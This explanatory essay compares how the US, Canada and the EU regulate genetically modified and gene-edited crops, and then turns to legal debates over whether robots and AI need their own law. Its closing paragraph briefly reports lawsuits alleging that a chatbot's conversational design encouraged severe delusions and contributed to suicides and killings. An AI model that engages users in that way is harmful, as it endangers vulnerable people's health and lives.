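# GMO exceptionalism and AI exceptionalism: when a technology should have its own law

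## How genetically modified crops came under different kinds of law

In everyday speech, a genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA someone has altered in a laboratory. Governments already disagreed about the law for such crops before farmers began growing them commercially in the mid-1990s. Some wrote new legislation for genetic modification, while others relied on existing laws for seeds, food and pesticides. Lawyers have disagreed in a similar way about whether the internet, robots and now artificial intelligence (AI) need their own law or whether general law is enough. The argument over crops started earlier and has produced some forty years of rules, lawsuits and revisions.

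In 2013, genetically modified crops covered over 70 million hectares in the United States and less than 0.1 million in the European Union (EU), according to Kenneally and O'Farrell's *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*. Law is only part of the reason for this gap, since public attitudes differ too.

### Breeding methods and legal terms

Breeders have always changed plants' genes, at first by selecting and crossing. In the 1940s they began using mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without adding foreign DNA. Traditional mutagenesis uses radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and breeders keep the few useful plants. Kenneally and O'Farrell count more than 3,400 crop varieties made this way. In the 1970s scientists began using recombinant DNA techniques, joining DNA from different sources in the laboratory and putting the result into an organism.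 These techniques produced the first genetically modified crops. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which dates from 2012, let scientists change DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any foreign DNA behind.

Exceptionalism is the view that a technology differs enough from others to need its own rules or institutions. Someone who wants a separate approval procedure for genetically modified maize, on top of the rules for all maize, is an exceptionalist about crops. Writers on biotechnology seldom use the word and instead argue about "product versus process", a dispute over the regulatory trigger, the fact that brings a thing under a set of rules. In process-based regulation, the trigger is the method used to make the thing, so a maize plant comes under the rules because its developer used recombinant DNA. In product-based regulation, the trigger is a characteristic of the finished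 thing, so any maize that tolerates a weedkiller comes under the rules, regardless of how it was bred.

Laws also differ in what they target. Technology-specific law targets a technology or a technical feature, as an EU directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) does, while technology-neutral law, or general law, targets conduct or harm. The US Plant Protection Act, for example, forbids anyone to move a plant pest across state lines without authorisation, whether the pest came from a laboratory or the wild.

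### The United States: existing statutes and three agencies

The first American rules governed the technique of recombinant DNA. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, scientists called for strict self-governance of recombinant DNA work until they understood its safety better, and the National Institutes of Health turned their principles into binding guidance for the research it funded. Wolt and Wolf (2018) write in *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* that, as commercial products neared the market, congressional hearings concluded that existing statutes were adequate but would benefit from some clarification. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Without adding a statute, it divided the products of biotechnology among three agencies, each working under laws it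 already administered.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, has held since 1992 that food from recombinant-DNA plants is substantially equivalent to food already on sale, unless some characteristic of the food itself raises a safety question. Developers consult the agency voluntarily. In 2001 it proposed requiring them to submit an assessment before marketing, but it never acted on the proposal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, reviews the insecticidal protein in plants that make their own insecticide, but not the plants themselves. For plants that tolerate a weedkiller, it reviews human and environmental exposure to the weedkiller.

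The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) protects plants from pests, and one set of its rules applies specifically to genetically engineered organisms. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued these regulations, Part 340, in 1987. Under the current version, described in USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a genetically engineered organism is a "regulated article" if the DNA's donor, its recipient, or the vector that carried it is a plant pest, or if APHIS has reason to believe that the engineered organism is one. The developer then needs a permit, or in simpler cases files a notification, before moving the organism or releasing it outdoors. To end these requirements permanently, the developer must petition for nonregulated status and show that the organism poses no plant pest risk.

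Although Wolt and Wolf are right that American regulation has mostly concerned the product, Part 340 regulates partly by product and partly by process. It never covers a plant bred without genetic engineering. It may cover an engineered plant merely because the developer inserted the DNA with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants and is a standard laboratory tool. But an engineered plant with no link to a plant pest can fall outside it. In 2011, USDA told the company Scotts that its weedkiller-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, made with a gene gun and without plant-pest DNA, was not a regulated article.

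In May 2020 USDA tried to change what triggers regulation by issuing the SECURE rule. The rule, the first complete rewrite of Part 340, focused more on the organism's properties and less on the method used to make it. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck it down because APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act in issuing it, and the pre-2020 regulations came back into force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), APHIS went back to its earlier procedures.

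On 15 May 2026 USDA invited comments, due by 15 June, on what to do next. It asked, among other things, whether it could regulate modified organisms under Part 330, its general rules on plant pests, instead of Part 340. That would replace a technology-specific regulation with a technology-neutral one under the same statute. As of early December 2026, USDA does not appear to have proposed a rule since then, and developers still use the old petition route. APHIS announced one such petition on 9 November (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

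### Canada: a novel trait, however obtained

Canada regulates plants according to their traits, whatever technique produced them. Under Part V of its Seeds Regulations, a developer needs authorisation to release a plant with a "novel trait". Roughly, a trait is novel if someone has deliberately selected, created or introduced it and it is not substantially equivalent, in use and safety, to the traits already available to growers in Canada in the same species. Novel traits can come from recombinant DNA, mutagenesis, gene editing or ordinary crossing.

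When the Canadian Food Inspection Agency reviews a plant, it considers whether the plant could become a weed, pass the trait to wild relatives, become a plant pest, harm other organisms or reduce biodiversity. Health Canada applies a separate novelty test to food. The regime is product-based, but it goes beyond ordinary seed law by requiring an extra review for novel varieties.

### The European Union: a law for genetic modification

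The European Union legislated for the technology itself, first in 1990 and then in *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). The Directive defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. Its annexes add lists of techniques to the definition, and Zimny and Eriksson's *Exclusion or exemption from risk regulation?* (2020) explains how they fit together.

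- Annex I A, Part 1 names techniques that result in a GMO, recombinant DNA among them. The list is open, so other techniques can count too.
- Annex I A, Part 2 names techniques that do not result in a GMO, such as in vitro fertilisation. This list is closed.
- Annex I B names techniques that do produce GMOs, but GMOs to which the Directive does not apply. They are mutagenesis and certain kinds of cell fusion, on condition that the breeder uses no recombinant DNA.

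A GMO outside Annex I B can be authorised only after a risk assessment, and must then be labelled, traced and monitored. A GMO exempt under Annex I B may still face national restrictions, while a plant that is not a GMO has the same status as any conventional plant throughout the EU.

The text of the EU Directive does not clearly fit its usual description as the model of process-based regulation. Eriksson (2018), in *Recovering the Original Intentions of Risk Assessment and Management*, argues that the definition of a GMO requires a result as well as a technique. The entry for recombinant DNA in Annex I A refers to forming new combinations of genetic material and incorporating them into a host in which they do not naturally occur. On his reading, a developer who uses the technique but ends up with no such combination in the organism has not made a GMO. Eriksson also cites the European Commission's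 1988 draft of the first directive, which described the focus on techniques as a first step towards a more organism-related approach. His argument is a good one for recombinant DNA, but it is harder to extend to the whole Directive, because Annex I B treats mutagenesis as genetic modification even though it does not recombine genetic material.

### The ruling of 25 July 2018

Annex I B exempts "mutagenesis" without specifying which kind. The omission hardly mattered in 2001, but it became important once scientists could edit genes, because many edits are mutations at a chosen place in the genome.

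The case that settled the point began with plants bred by an older method. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and other applicants asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to strike out the national exemption for mutagenesis and ban herbicide-tolerant rapeseed bred that way. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier (2020), in *The Judgment of the CJEU of 25 July 2018 on Mutagenesis*, point out that every herbicide-tolerant variety then in the EU's common seed catalogue came from random mutagenesis of cells in culture, not gene editing. The French court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the Directive.

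The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-528/16 Confédération paysanne and Others* (2018) held that organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs. It limited the exemption to organisms made by established techniques, which breeders had already put to various uses and which had proved safe over many years. Member states may regulate even the exempt organisms, so long as they respect the rest of EU law. The Court took the safety-record test from recital 17 in the Directive's preamble and read the exemption narrowly, as EU courts usually read exemptions. Many breeders and scientists had expected the opposite after a more favourable opinion from the Court's Advocate General, but Vives-Vallés and Collonnier show that legal scholars had anticipated most of the reasoning.

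Most readers took the ruling to mean that every gene-edited plant is a regulated GMO, whether the edit changed a single letter of DNA or inserted a long stretch. Zimny and Eriksson note that more nuanced readings exist. Following the third part of the answer, the Conseil d'État held in February 2020 that plants from random mutagenesis of cells in culture belonged under the GMO rules, which would have covered the varieties in dispute. The Court of Justice narrowed that ruling in 2023, in case C-688/21, holding that using cell culture does not by itself take a plant outside the exemption.

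### The 2026 regulation

In 2021, a European Commission study concluded that the GMO legislation did not suit plants from certain newer techniques, and the Commission proposed a new law in 2023. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026/1388) became law on 17 June 2026. It covers plants from targeted mutagenesis, which changes chosen places in the genome, and from cisgenesis, which inserts DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing. The old rules still apply to plants with DNA from species outside the gene pool available to breeders, and to gene-edited animals and microorganisms. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) count the exclusion of animals and microorganisms among the reform's limits.

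The Regulation sorts the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the test for this is largely numerical. In targeted mutagenesis, each change may substitute or insert at most 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or delete any number. A protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes. Cisgenic insertions can be any length, but in general they must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes. A plant may have at most 20 changes in total per monoploid genome (a single set of chromosomes).

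The developer must obtain a declaration of category 1 status before running a field trial in the EU or selling the plant. The authorities check whether the plant meets the criteria but do not assess risk. A plant that qualifies is exempt from the GMO rules, although its seed must carry a label, a public database lists it, and organic farmers may not use it. All other plants covered by the Regulation fall into category 2, which keeps authorisation, labelling and traceability but adapts the data that developers must supply.

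However small the edit, a plant cannot qualify for category 1 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance and the developer intended the modification to give it that trait.

Under the EU's Regulation on plants made with new genomic techniques, the technique used still decides whether a plant is covered. The genetic result and the intended trait then decide its category. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of the European Parliament's announcement, is therefore about half right in describing a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics rather than how they were made. According to the European Commission, the Regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules.

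### One herbicide-tolerant crop under three regimes

Farmers like herbicide-tolerant crops because they can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Breeders have produced this trait in several ways, which makes it a useful test case. Clearfield varieties, which include wheat, rice, sunflower, lentil, maize and canola (a type of rapeseed), tolerate imidazolinones, a family of herbicides. None is a product of recombinant DNA. Breeders obtained the trait through induced mutagenesis, tissue culture or the selection of natural mutants (Tagliabue, 2017, *Product, not process!*). Only some Clearfield crops therefore come from chemical treatment, including some of the canola, which is the first case in the table. The other rows are hypothetical cases in which a developer gives canola a comparable tolerance by other means.

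| How the developer made the canola | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis (as in some Clearfield canola) | Outside Part 340 | Review if the trait is novel | A GMO, but exempt from the Directive; national rules possible |
| Recombinant DNA | Part 340 applies if there is a plant-pest link; voluntary FDA consultation | Review if the trait is novel | Full GMO authorisation, labelling and traceability |
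| Gene editing, with no foreign DNA left | Generally outside Part 340 | Review if the trait is novel | Full GMO rules now; category 2 from 17 July 2028 |

In the United States, the EPA regulates the herbicide in every case, because pesticide law covers the spray however the crop came to tolerate it. USDA's role depends on how the crop was made. The developer of the recombinant-DNA canola would probably have to petition USDA, as Bayer has done for a cotton that resists several herbicides. PolicyRisk's *USDA Tweaks Paperwork for Importing GMO Plants and Critters* lists that petition as open for comment until 20 November 2026. The process can be slow. Litigation over herbicide-tolerant alfalfa reached the Supreme Court, and USDA fully deregulated the crop only in 2011, after an environmental impact statement that drew 135,000 public comments. The developer of the gene-edited canola can instead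 send USDA's APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry, and needs no APHIS permit if the answer is no.

The Canadian entry is the same in every row of the table, and Canadian regulators have applied the rule that way. In 1995 they assessed a canola made tolerant to imidazolinone herbicides by chemical mutagenesis as a plant with a novel trait, the same year they assessed canola made with recombinant DNA.

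The EU treats plants from chemical mutagenesis and edited plants most differently. A Clearfield-type tolerance can come from changing a single nucleotide, far below the limit of 20, but an edited canola with exactly that change would still go into category 2 because the change makes it tolerate a herbicide. The reason given in the Regulation's preamble is that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can breed resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the rule applies only to plants from the new techniques, and canola from chemical mutagenesis keeps its exemption under the 2001 Directive.

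## The dispute over whether genetic modification deserves special rules

Herbicide-tolerant canola raises the same worry about resistant weeds whether its tolerance comes from chemical mutagenesis or gene editing. People who want the law to treat the two plants alike can cite many scientific committees in support. People who would treat them differently argue mainly from uncertainty and the right to choose what one eats. A smaller group, mostly social scientists and philosophers, thinks both camps have framed the question badly.

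### The case for product-based rules

In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, published *Introduction of Recombinant DNA-Engineered Organisms into the Environment*. The committee found no evidence of hazards unique to recombinant DNA techniques or to moving genes between unrelated organisms. It judged the risks to be "the same in kind" as those of releasing unmodified organisms or organisms changed by other methods. It concluded that regulators should assess the organism and the environment it will enter, however the organism was produced. An engineered plant can still be toxic or become a weed, as can a conventionally bred one.

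Five federal agencies then asked the Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, for criteria they could apply to field tests, and it published *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* in 1989. Its committee saw "no conceptual distinction" between classical and molecular methods of modification. It expected crops with similar traits to pose the same risks whichever method produced them, and it thought molecular methods would leave breeders more certain of what they had introduced. A regulator would start with familiarity, asking whether the plant and its surroundings resembled earlier introductions that carried negligible risk. If they did, the test could go ahead under established practice. If not, the regulator would ask whether the grower could confine the plant, and what would happen if confinement failed. The committee warned that "familiar does not necessarily mean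 safe", since a familiar case is one that people know enough about to judge.

Cohrssen and Miller (2018), in *We Need Smarter Regulation of Food and Agricultural Biotechnology*, call the 1989 study the "most comprehensive and unequivocal analysis" of the risks. Its scope was narrower than that suggests, because the committee considered field tests but not human health, large-scale commercial planting or the social questions that come with such planting.

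*Regulation of Current and Future Genetically Engineered Crops*, a chapter of a 2016 National Academies report, could draw on twenty years of commercial growing. The report's committee found it hard to conceive of a wholly new category of hazard arising from any breeding method, with the possible exception of gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. It also recalled a 2004 finding that some methods, including mutagenesis, are more likely than others to cause unintended effects. On this view, a rule that covers recombinant DNA but exempts mutagenesis is both under-inclusive, because it misses cases that pose the risk it is aimed at, and over-inclusive, because it covers cases that do not.

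*Regulatory Barriers to the Development of Innovative Agricultural Biotechnology* (McHughen, Bradford and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from rice. Breeders moved a gene for disease resistance, Xa21, from a wild relative into cultivated rice, once by crossing and once with recombinant DNA. The crossed rice could enter breeding programmes without review. The developers shelved the engineered rice because it also contained a fragment of plant virus DNA and so needed extensive approvals.

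The 2016 committee recommended a different trigger for requiring approval before sale, based on how novel a new variety's traits are, how uncertain the severity of any harm is, and how much exposure to expect. This is close in concept to Canada's rule. The main difficulty, which the committee recognized, is that any breeding method can produce something novel by accident, and the size of a genetic change is a poor guide to its effect. For example, changing two nucleotides in one gene can make a plant resist the herbicide glyphosate. A regulator that took novelty seriously might have to test far more varieties than it does now, many of them conventional.

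The committee proposed a screening step. Laboratories would compare a new plant's DNA, and the molecules its cells produce, with those of a close relative grown beside it. If they found no unexpected differences, the plant would need little further testing. No regulator required such screening in 2016, and the methods for proteins and other molecules were less advanced than those for DNA. In *Toward product-based regulation of crops* (2022), Gould, Amasino and colleagues argue that separating engineered from conventional crops made some sense in the 1980s but is "no longer scientifically defensible", and that regulators should use molecular characterisation to assess new crops however breeders made them. Conventional breeders, who in most countries face no safety review before sale, would then have to accept at least a first screen. Political support for that would probably be harder to win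 than support for lighter rules on engineered crops.

Supporters of product-based rules disagree about how much regulation there should be. The 2016 committee considered letting all new varieties go to market without prior review, but rejected the idea because importing countries would be unlikely to accept a crop that its home regulators had not approved, and public trust would suffer. Conko and Miller (2005), in *Agricultural Biotechnology*, want much less government involvement but would keep some review. They favour a model from Stanford University in which experts sort crops into risk categories by properties such as weediness and the tendency to cross with valuable local varieties. Depending on its category, a crop could be completely exempt, require only a postcard to the regulator, need case-by-case review, or be prohibited. Some field trials that are now unregulated would be regulated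 under this model.

### What regulation costs

The cost figure that supporters of product-based rules often quote comes from the industry. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed the six major developers of biotech crops for CropLife International, their trade association. It put the cost of discovering, developing and authorising a new trait at $136 million and the time at 13 years. About $35 million of this, or 26%, went on regulatory testing and registration. The survey covered large commercial launches, of crops that companies had commercialised in two countries and that at least five others had approved for import, according to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011). When CropLife Australia (2011) announced the results, it also called on governments to revisit their requirements.

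Henry Miller, who co-wrote the 2005 and 2018 papers, has long campaigned for product-based rules. In 2005 he and Conko called regulation "a huge punitive tax on a superior technology". They also accused some large companies of lobbying early on for excessive rules, partly to keep out smaller competitors. In 2018 Cohrssen and Miller wrote for a project of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. They combined the $35 million with the 120 or more USDA-approved engineered seeds and concluded that developers had spent billions of dollars on "superfluous, redundant" requirements. The calculation assumes that a figure for major global launches fits all 120 seeds, and that none of the testing was worth doing.

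Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, collected more than 70 cost estimates, ranging from $73,000 for one event (a single insertion of DNA into a plant's genome) in one market to the industry's $35 million. Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. Economists usually add up the direct cost of compliance in one country, while the industry survey covers a worldwide launch. Firms keep their figures private, so outsiders cannot check them. McHughen and colleagues, who favour product-based rules, cite an academic estimate of $7 million to $15 million per event alongside the industry's higher one.

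A follow-up survey of four large developers put the total cost at about $115 million and the time at 16.5 years, according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). The regulatory phase accounted for 37.6% of the cost, or roughly $43 million. If the two surveys counted regulatory costs in the same way, those costs rose while the total fell.

Small developers have the strongest complaint. According to McHughen and colleagues, universities and small firms had produced almost a thousand engineered events in specialty and small-market crops, but only two engineered crops from public institutions, a papaya and a short-lived flax, had reached the US market. The 2016 committee also accepted that regulatory costs can keep out public researchers and small seed companies. A fixed cost is hardest to recover on a crop with few buyers. Phillips and Williams calculate that a company earning $10 a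 hectare would be unlikely to recover even the lowest likely regulatory costs within ten years in at least 40 maize-growing countries.

None of these figures compares a process-based system with a product-based one. Canada has a product-based system, which regulates by trait, and Health Canada estimated that a company typically needs seven to ten years of product development to compile the data for a novel food. The evidence therefore supports cheaper review, especially for small crops, more strongly than it supports any particular rule for deciding which products need review.

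### The case for process-based rules

Some ecologists accepted much of the scientific case for product-based rules but had doubts early on. In *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, Tiedje, Colwell and colleagues (1989) wanted regulators to judge organisms by their biological properties rather than by the techniques that produced them. But they noted that molecular and cellular techniques can produce many new combinations of properties that other techniques cannot, and thought the resulting organisms might often deserve more scrutiny. They also warned that knowing a plant's DNA precisely is not enough to fully predict how it will behave outdoors.

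On this argument, the use of genetic engineering serves as a proxy for novelty. Regulators cannot list in advance every trait that might cause trouble, but a developer always knows whether it used recombinant DNA. Limiting review to engineered crops also keeps the workload manageable. In 2002 another National Research Council committee saw a need to re-evaluate the environmental effects of conventional crops, but "for practical reasons" did not recommend regulating them immediately.

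Using the technique as a rough guide to novelty was more reasonable in 1989, when most engineered plants contained genes from unrelated species, than it is today. Some edited plants are now genetically indistinguishable from conventional ones, and the 2016 committee thought that new techniques would quickly make any legal definition based on the old ones obsolete.

Gene editing has also revived the fear that an unfamiliar technique may fail in unforeseen ways. In *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany*, Ely, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) describe several objections to lighter rules for edited crops. These objections predate the EU's 2026 reform, but they apply to its category 1 plants, which are exempt from risk assessment.

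- **Unintended mutations.** Editing tools can change DNA at places the breeder did not intend, and some regulators have therefore wanted a case-by-case evaluation of every edited plant. Other scientists reply that such mutations are extremely rare and that breeders can deal with them. Supporters of the reform can add that the EU already exempts traditional mutagenesis, which is among the methods more prone to unintended effects.
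- **Temporary foreign DNA.** Editing often involves putting foreign DNA into the plant for a while, even if breeders later select plants without it. This objection has force only for someone who cares about the process itself, or who doubts that breeders always remove the DNA.
- **Detection.** Some edited plants look exactly like natural mutants, so inspectors cannot identify them by testing. The label that the EU requires on the seed does not reach a shopper who wants to avoid edited food.

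Supporters of product-based regulation can also criticize the reform. Category 1 depends largely on numerical limits, but the 2016 committee held that the size of a change has little to do with its risk. Excluding herbicide-tolerant plants addresses the glyphosate example, but a small edit can have a large effect on other traits too.

Some people object to genetic engineering whatever its risks. In a comment on the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2000, the then Prince of Wales said that science should help people "to understand how nature works, not to change what nature is". Others want to know how their food was made. A rule based only on the traits of the finished plant does not address these concerns, because they are about how the plant was produced.

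The usual reply is that the market can serve them through voluntary labels. To some extent it does. By 2016 the Non-GMO Project, an American labelling scheme, reported 1,500 participating brands with annual sales of more than $11 billion. The 2016 committee thought mandatory labels were not justified to protect public health, but acknowledged that labels serve other purposes. Voluntary labelling works less well for edited crops, because a food company can avoid an ingredient only if someone earlier in the supply chain has disclosed how it was made. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The regulation of genetic technologies*, written during a British government consultation on gene editing, questions the assumption that it is enough to control risk and leave the rest to the market.

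### Is "product versus process" the right question?

Kuzma, a specialist in biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, argued in *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering* (2016) that framing the debate as product versus process is "neither logical nor scientific". A product's traits depend partly on the process that made it, so information about the process can be scientifically relevant. She rejects the idea that only product-based regulation is science-based. In her view, people who argue for product-based or process-based regulation are often expressing how much regulation they want.

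A popular argument for product-based rules supports her. Critics of the EU's exemption for mutagenesis cite the finding that mutagenesis is more likely than some other methods to cause unintended effects. In doing so, they accept that the method used carries some information about risk. How much that information adds once a laboratory has examined the finished plant is a separate question, and it should matter less as screening improves.

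In *Governance of Gene-edited Plants* (2022), Kuzma interprets the history of American regulation as a struggle over which issues count. The scientists who organised the Asilomar conference limited the discussion to laboratory safety and largely excluded critics. In 1983 environmental groups sued over a planned field test of Ice Minus, a modified bacterium meant to protect strawberry plants from frost. An appeals court agreed that the National Institutes of Health had not considered environmental concerns as rigorously as the law required. The lawsuit helped prompt the congressional hearings and White House work that led to the Coordinated Framework.

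Campaigners could bring such cases because they knew what developers were planning. Kuzma argues that the United States now lets gene-edited crops reach the market without public disclosure or tracking, and that this endangers the crops' legitimacy and the government's ability to respond to new problems. In *Regulating Gene Edited Crops* (2018), she had warned that advocates sincerely wanted to avoid the troubles of the first generation of genetically modified crops but were making choices likely to repeat them.

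In a 1995 study that Ely and colleagues revisit, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, distinguished three regulatory cultures. American regulators focused on products and on physical risks to health and the environment. British regulators focused on the process and also considered wider social risks. German regulation addressed the whole programme of biotechnology, including its political risks. Jasanoff later traced such differences to "civic epistemologies", her term for how a country's citizens expect the state to produce, test and use knowledge. She described the American style as contentious, the British as communitarian and the German as consensus-seeking.

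Ely and colleagues followed the three countries from 1986 to early 2021 and found that these cultures could change. The United States largely kept its product-based approach, while Britain and Germany mixed elements of process and programme at different stages. New laws and political events changed who could take part in the argument. The EU's 1990 directive, for instance, shaped later debates about gene editing by treating GMOs as a category with unknown risks. Such comparisons explain why countries with access to the same science chose different laws, but they do not show which country chose well.

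*Technology Neutrality in European Regulation of GMOs* (Sandin, Munthe and Edvardsson Björnberg, 2021) defines technology neutrality in relation to a rule's rationale, the aim that is supposed to justify it. A rule for one technology is neutral to the extent that other technologies face similar rules in proportion to how much they resemble it in ways relevant to that aim. For example, if driving licences are meant to ensure road safety, drivers of electric and petrol cars need the same licence, because the cars are alike in that respect. A neutral law meant to limit emissions can treat the two cars differently because their emissions differ.

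A law can be more or less neutral on this definition, and neutrality does not determine how strict the law should be. The EU could make its law more neutral by relaxing the rules for engineered crops, or by imposing the same rules on conventional breeding. Sandin and colleagues observe that critics of EU law tend to conflate the complaint that it is inconsistent with the complaint that it is too strict.

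They test the definition on two proposals. A 2017 Dutch plan would have exempted plants made by any technique if the finished plant contained no recombinant DNA and only genetic material that traditional breeding could have transferred. This was more neutral than existing EU law with respect to the aim of safety. One version of a 2018 Norwegian plan would have begun with a review of public morals, and regulators would have refused weakly justified products before any risk assessment. The review appears neutral because it could apply to any technology, but if the public's moral objection is to genetic engineering itself, the technique is still part of the rationale.

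Much of the dispute depends on what a law is meant to achieve. If its only aim is safety, it needs a safety reason to treat two identical plants differently. If it also aims to let people avoid engineered food, the technique is relevant. The EU's rule on herbicide tolerance fails this test by its own rationale, because it does not cover canola produced by chemical mutagenesis. As Sandin and colleagues acknowledge, the definition has an obvious weakness, since a government can adjust its stated rationale to fit the rule.

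### What the evidence can settle

The evidence shows that the technique alone does not predict harm. Even Tiedje and colleagues, who expected engineered organisms to need more scrutiny, wanted regulators to judge them by their properties. The commercial record behind this conclusion is large, but herbicide tolerance and one type of insect resistance account for 99% of the area planted with genetically modified crops. Decades of growing these crops provide little evidence about a plant with many redesigned genes, so regulators have reason to examine unfamiliar traits closely, whatever method produced them.

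One of the clearest problems so far, the spread of weeds resistant to glyphosate, came from how farmers used a trait. The 2016 committee thought a monitoring requirement might have prevented the rapid spread. USDA held that it had no power to impose one after deregulating a crop.

Safety evidence cannot determine how much consent and choice should count. How much extra cost farmers and shoppers should bear so that others can avoid engineered food, for example, is a political choice. The National Academies committee concluded that "not all issues can be answered by science alone". In Brazil, a technical commission assesses safety, and a council of cabinet ministers can then weigh social and economic concerns. In practice the council accepts the commission's safety findings and steps in only on those concerns or matters of national interest. By 2014 Brazil had approved more than 35 engineered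 varieties and was the world's second-largest grower, so giving politicians a formal role need not keep the crops out.

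## The dispute over whether AI needs law of its own

In the mid-1990s, around the time farmers first planted engineered crops commercially, lawyers began arguing about whether computing needed its own law, focusing on the internet. Some early writers claimed that the internet was in effect a separate sovereign territory that no existing legal system could govern. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge and law professor, said in a keynote speech at a conference on internet law that the subject hardly deserved separate study.

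In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) retells the speech, which Easterbrook published in 1996. Many court cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, veterinary care and injuries from kicks. But Easterbrook argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would be "doomed to be shallow and to miss unifying principles". Students learn those principles from general subjects such as contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). Easterbrook was talking about what law schools should teach. Later writers have also used his comparison to argue against technology-specific statutes. That is a further claim, because a country may need a statute on horse racing even if no law school should offer a course on horses.

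Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, came to agree that the internet was in a sense unexceptional, but he thought it exposed ambiguities "latent" in the law. Lawyers therefore had to translate old principles for new conditions. Calo describes a case that fits this view. A federal court had to decide whether a Californian company could be sued in Pennsylvania because people there could open its website. The established rule required the company to have purposefully done business in the state, but that rule predated websites. The court held that an interactive site met the requirement and a passive one did not, though some other courts drew the line elsewhere.

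### A test for exceptional technologies

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expected robots to unsettle the law at least as much as the internet had. He defines a robot as an artificial system that can sense, process information and act on the world, at least to some degree. In his view, embodiment, emergence and social valence set robots apart.

Software embodied in a machine can injure people physically. American courts had shielded the software industry from many lawsuits, partly through a doctrine that bars tort claims for purely economic loss. Someone whose word processor froze and destroyed a manuscript would not think of suing. In 1996 Congress also protected online platforms from liability for what their users say, through Section 230. Calo expected lawmakers to struggle to extend such protection to machines that can physically injure people.

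Emergence is useful behaviour that nobody specifically programmed or predicted. A delivery robot might injure a passer-by in a way that neither its owner nor its maker intended or could have foreseen. Prosecutors usually have to prove the defendant's state of mind, and tort claimants that the harm was foreseeable, so the victim might have nobody to hold responsible.

Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. One American soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Calo thought the law might eventually need a category between person and thing.

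Whether robots are exceptional depends on what the word means. In a weak sense, a technology is exceptional if legislators think it needs new laws. Robots already met this test in 2015, because dozens of American states had passed laws on them. In a strong sense, a technology is exceptional if existing legal systems cannot govern it, as some people believed of the early internet. Calo prefers a moderate sense, in which a technology is exceptional if its widespread use requires "a systematic change to the law or legal institutions", rather than a few small amendments, to preserve society's existing balance of values or, where necessary, replace it.

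Railways and radio are among his examples. Negligence, the rule that people who fail to take reasonable care must pay for the harm they cause, is older than the railway, but railways helped make it a general basis for liability. Radio led the United States to create a separate commission in the 1920s, the forerunner of the Federal Communications Commission.

Calo suggested several changes that robots might bring:

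- In criminal law, legislators might create a minor offence for people who deploy a machine capable of a particular harm, if that harm then occurs, even though nobody intended it.
- In tort, foreseeability might matter less, and lawmakers might borrow from environmental and financial regulation, which tries to keep risks at a tolerable level.
- A Federal Robotics Commission might pool technical expertise for other agencies and the courts. When drivers alleged that a software fault made Toyota cars accelerate unexpectedly, the Department of Transportation had to enlist engineers from NASA.

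He admitted that this involved some guesswork. His historical examples also fall short of his own test, which is whether change really was necessary. He writes that people perceived the changes as necessary, but a legislature can create an agency it did not need.

### Fixed qualities or changing uses

In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, praises this account of the problems but rejects the idea that a technology has "essential qualities". The features that matter to lawyers depend on how people use a technology, and uses change. In the 1980s, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but by 2015 that was no longer its main use. Balkin would instead ask which problems a technology makes prominent in a society that already has laws and expectations.

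His best example is embodiment. He argues that physical injury stood out to American lawyers because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other harms caused by software. Software can also do catastrophic damage without physically injuring anyone, for instance when trading algorithms destabilise a securities market.

Events have since supported Balkin on this point. Some of the most serious claims now before the courts concern chatbots, which have no body, so social valence fits these cases much better than embodiment does. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that the conversational design of OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged severe delusions and led to suicides and killings.

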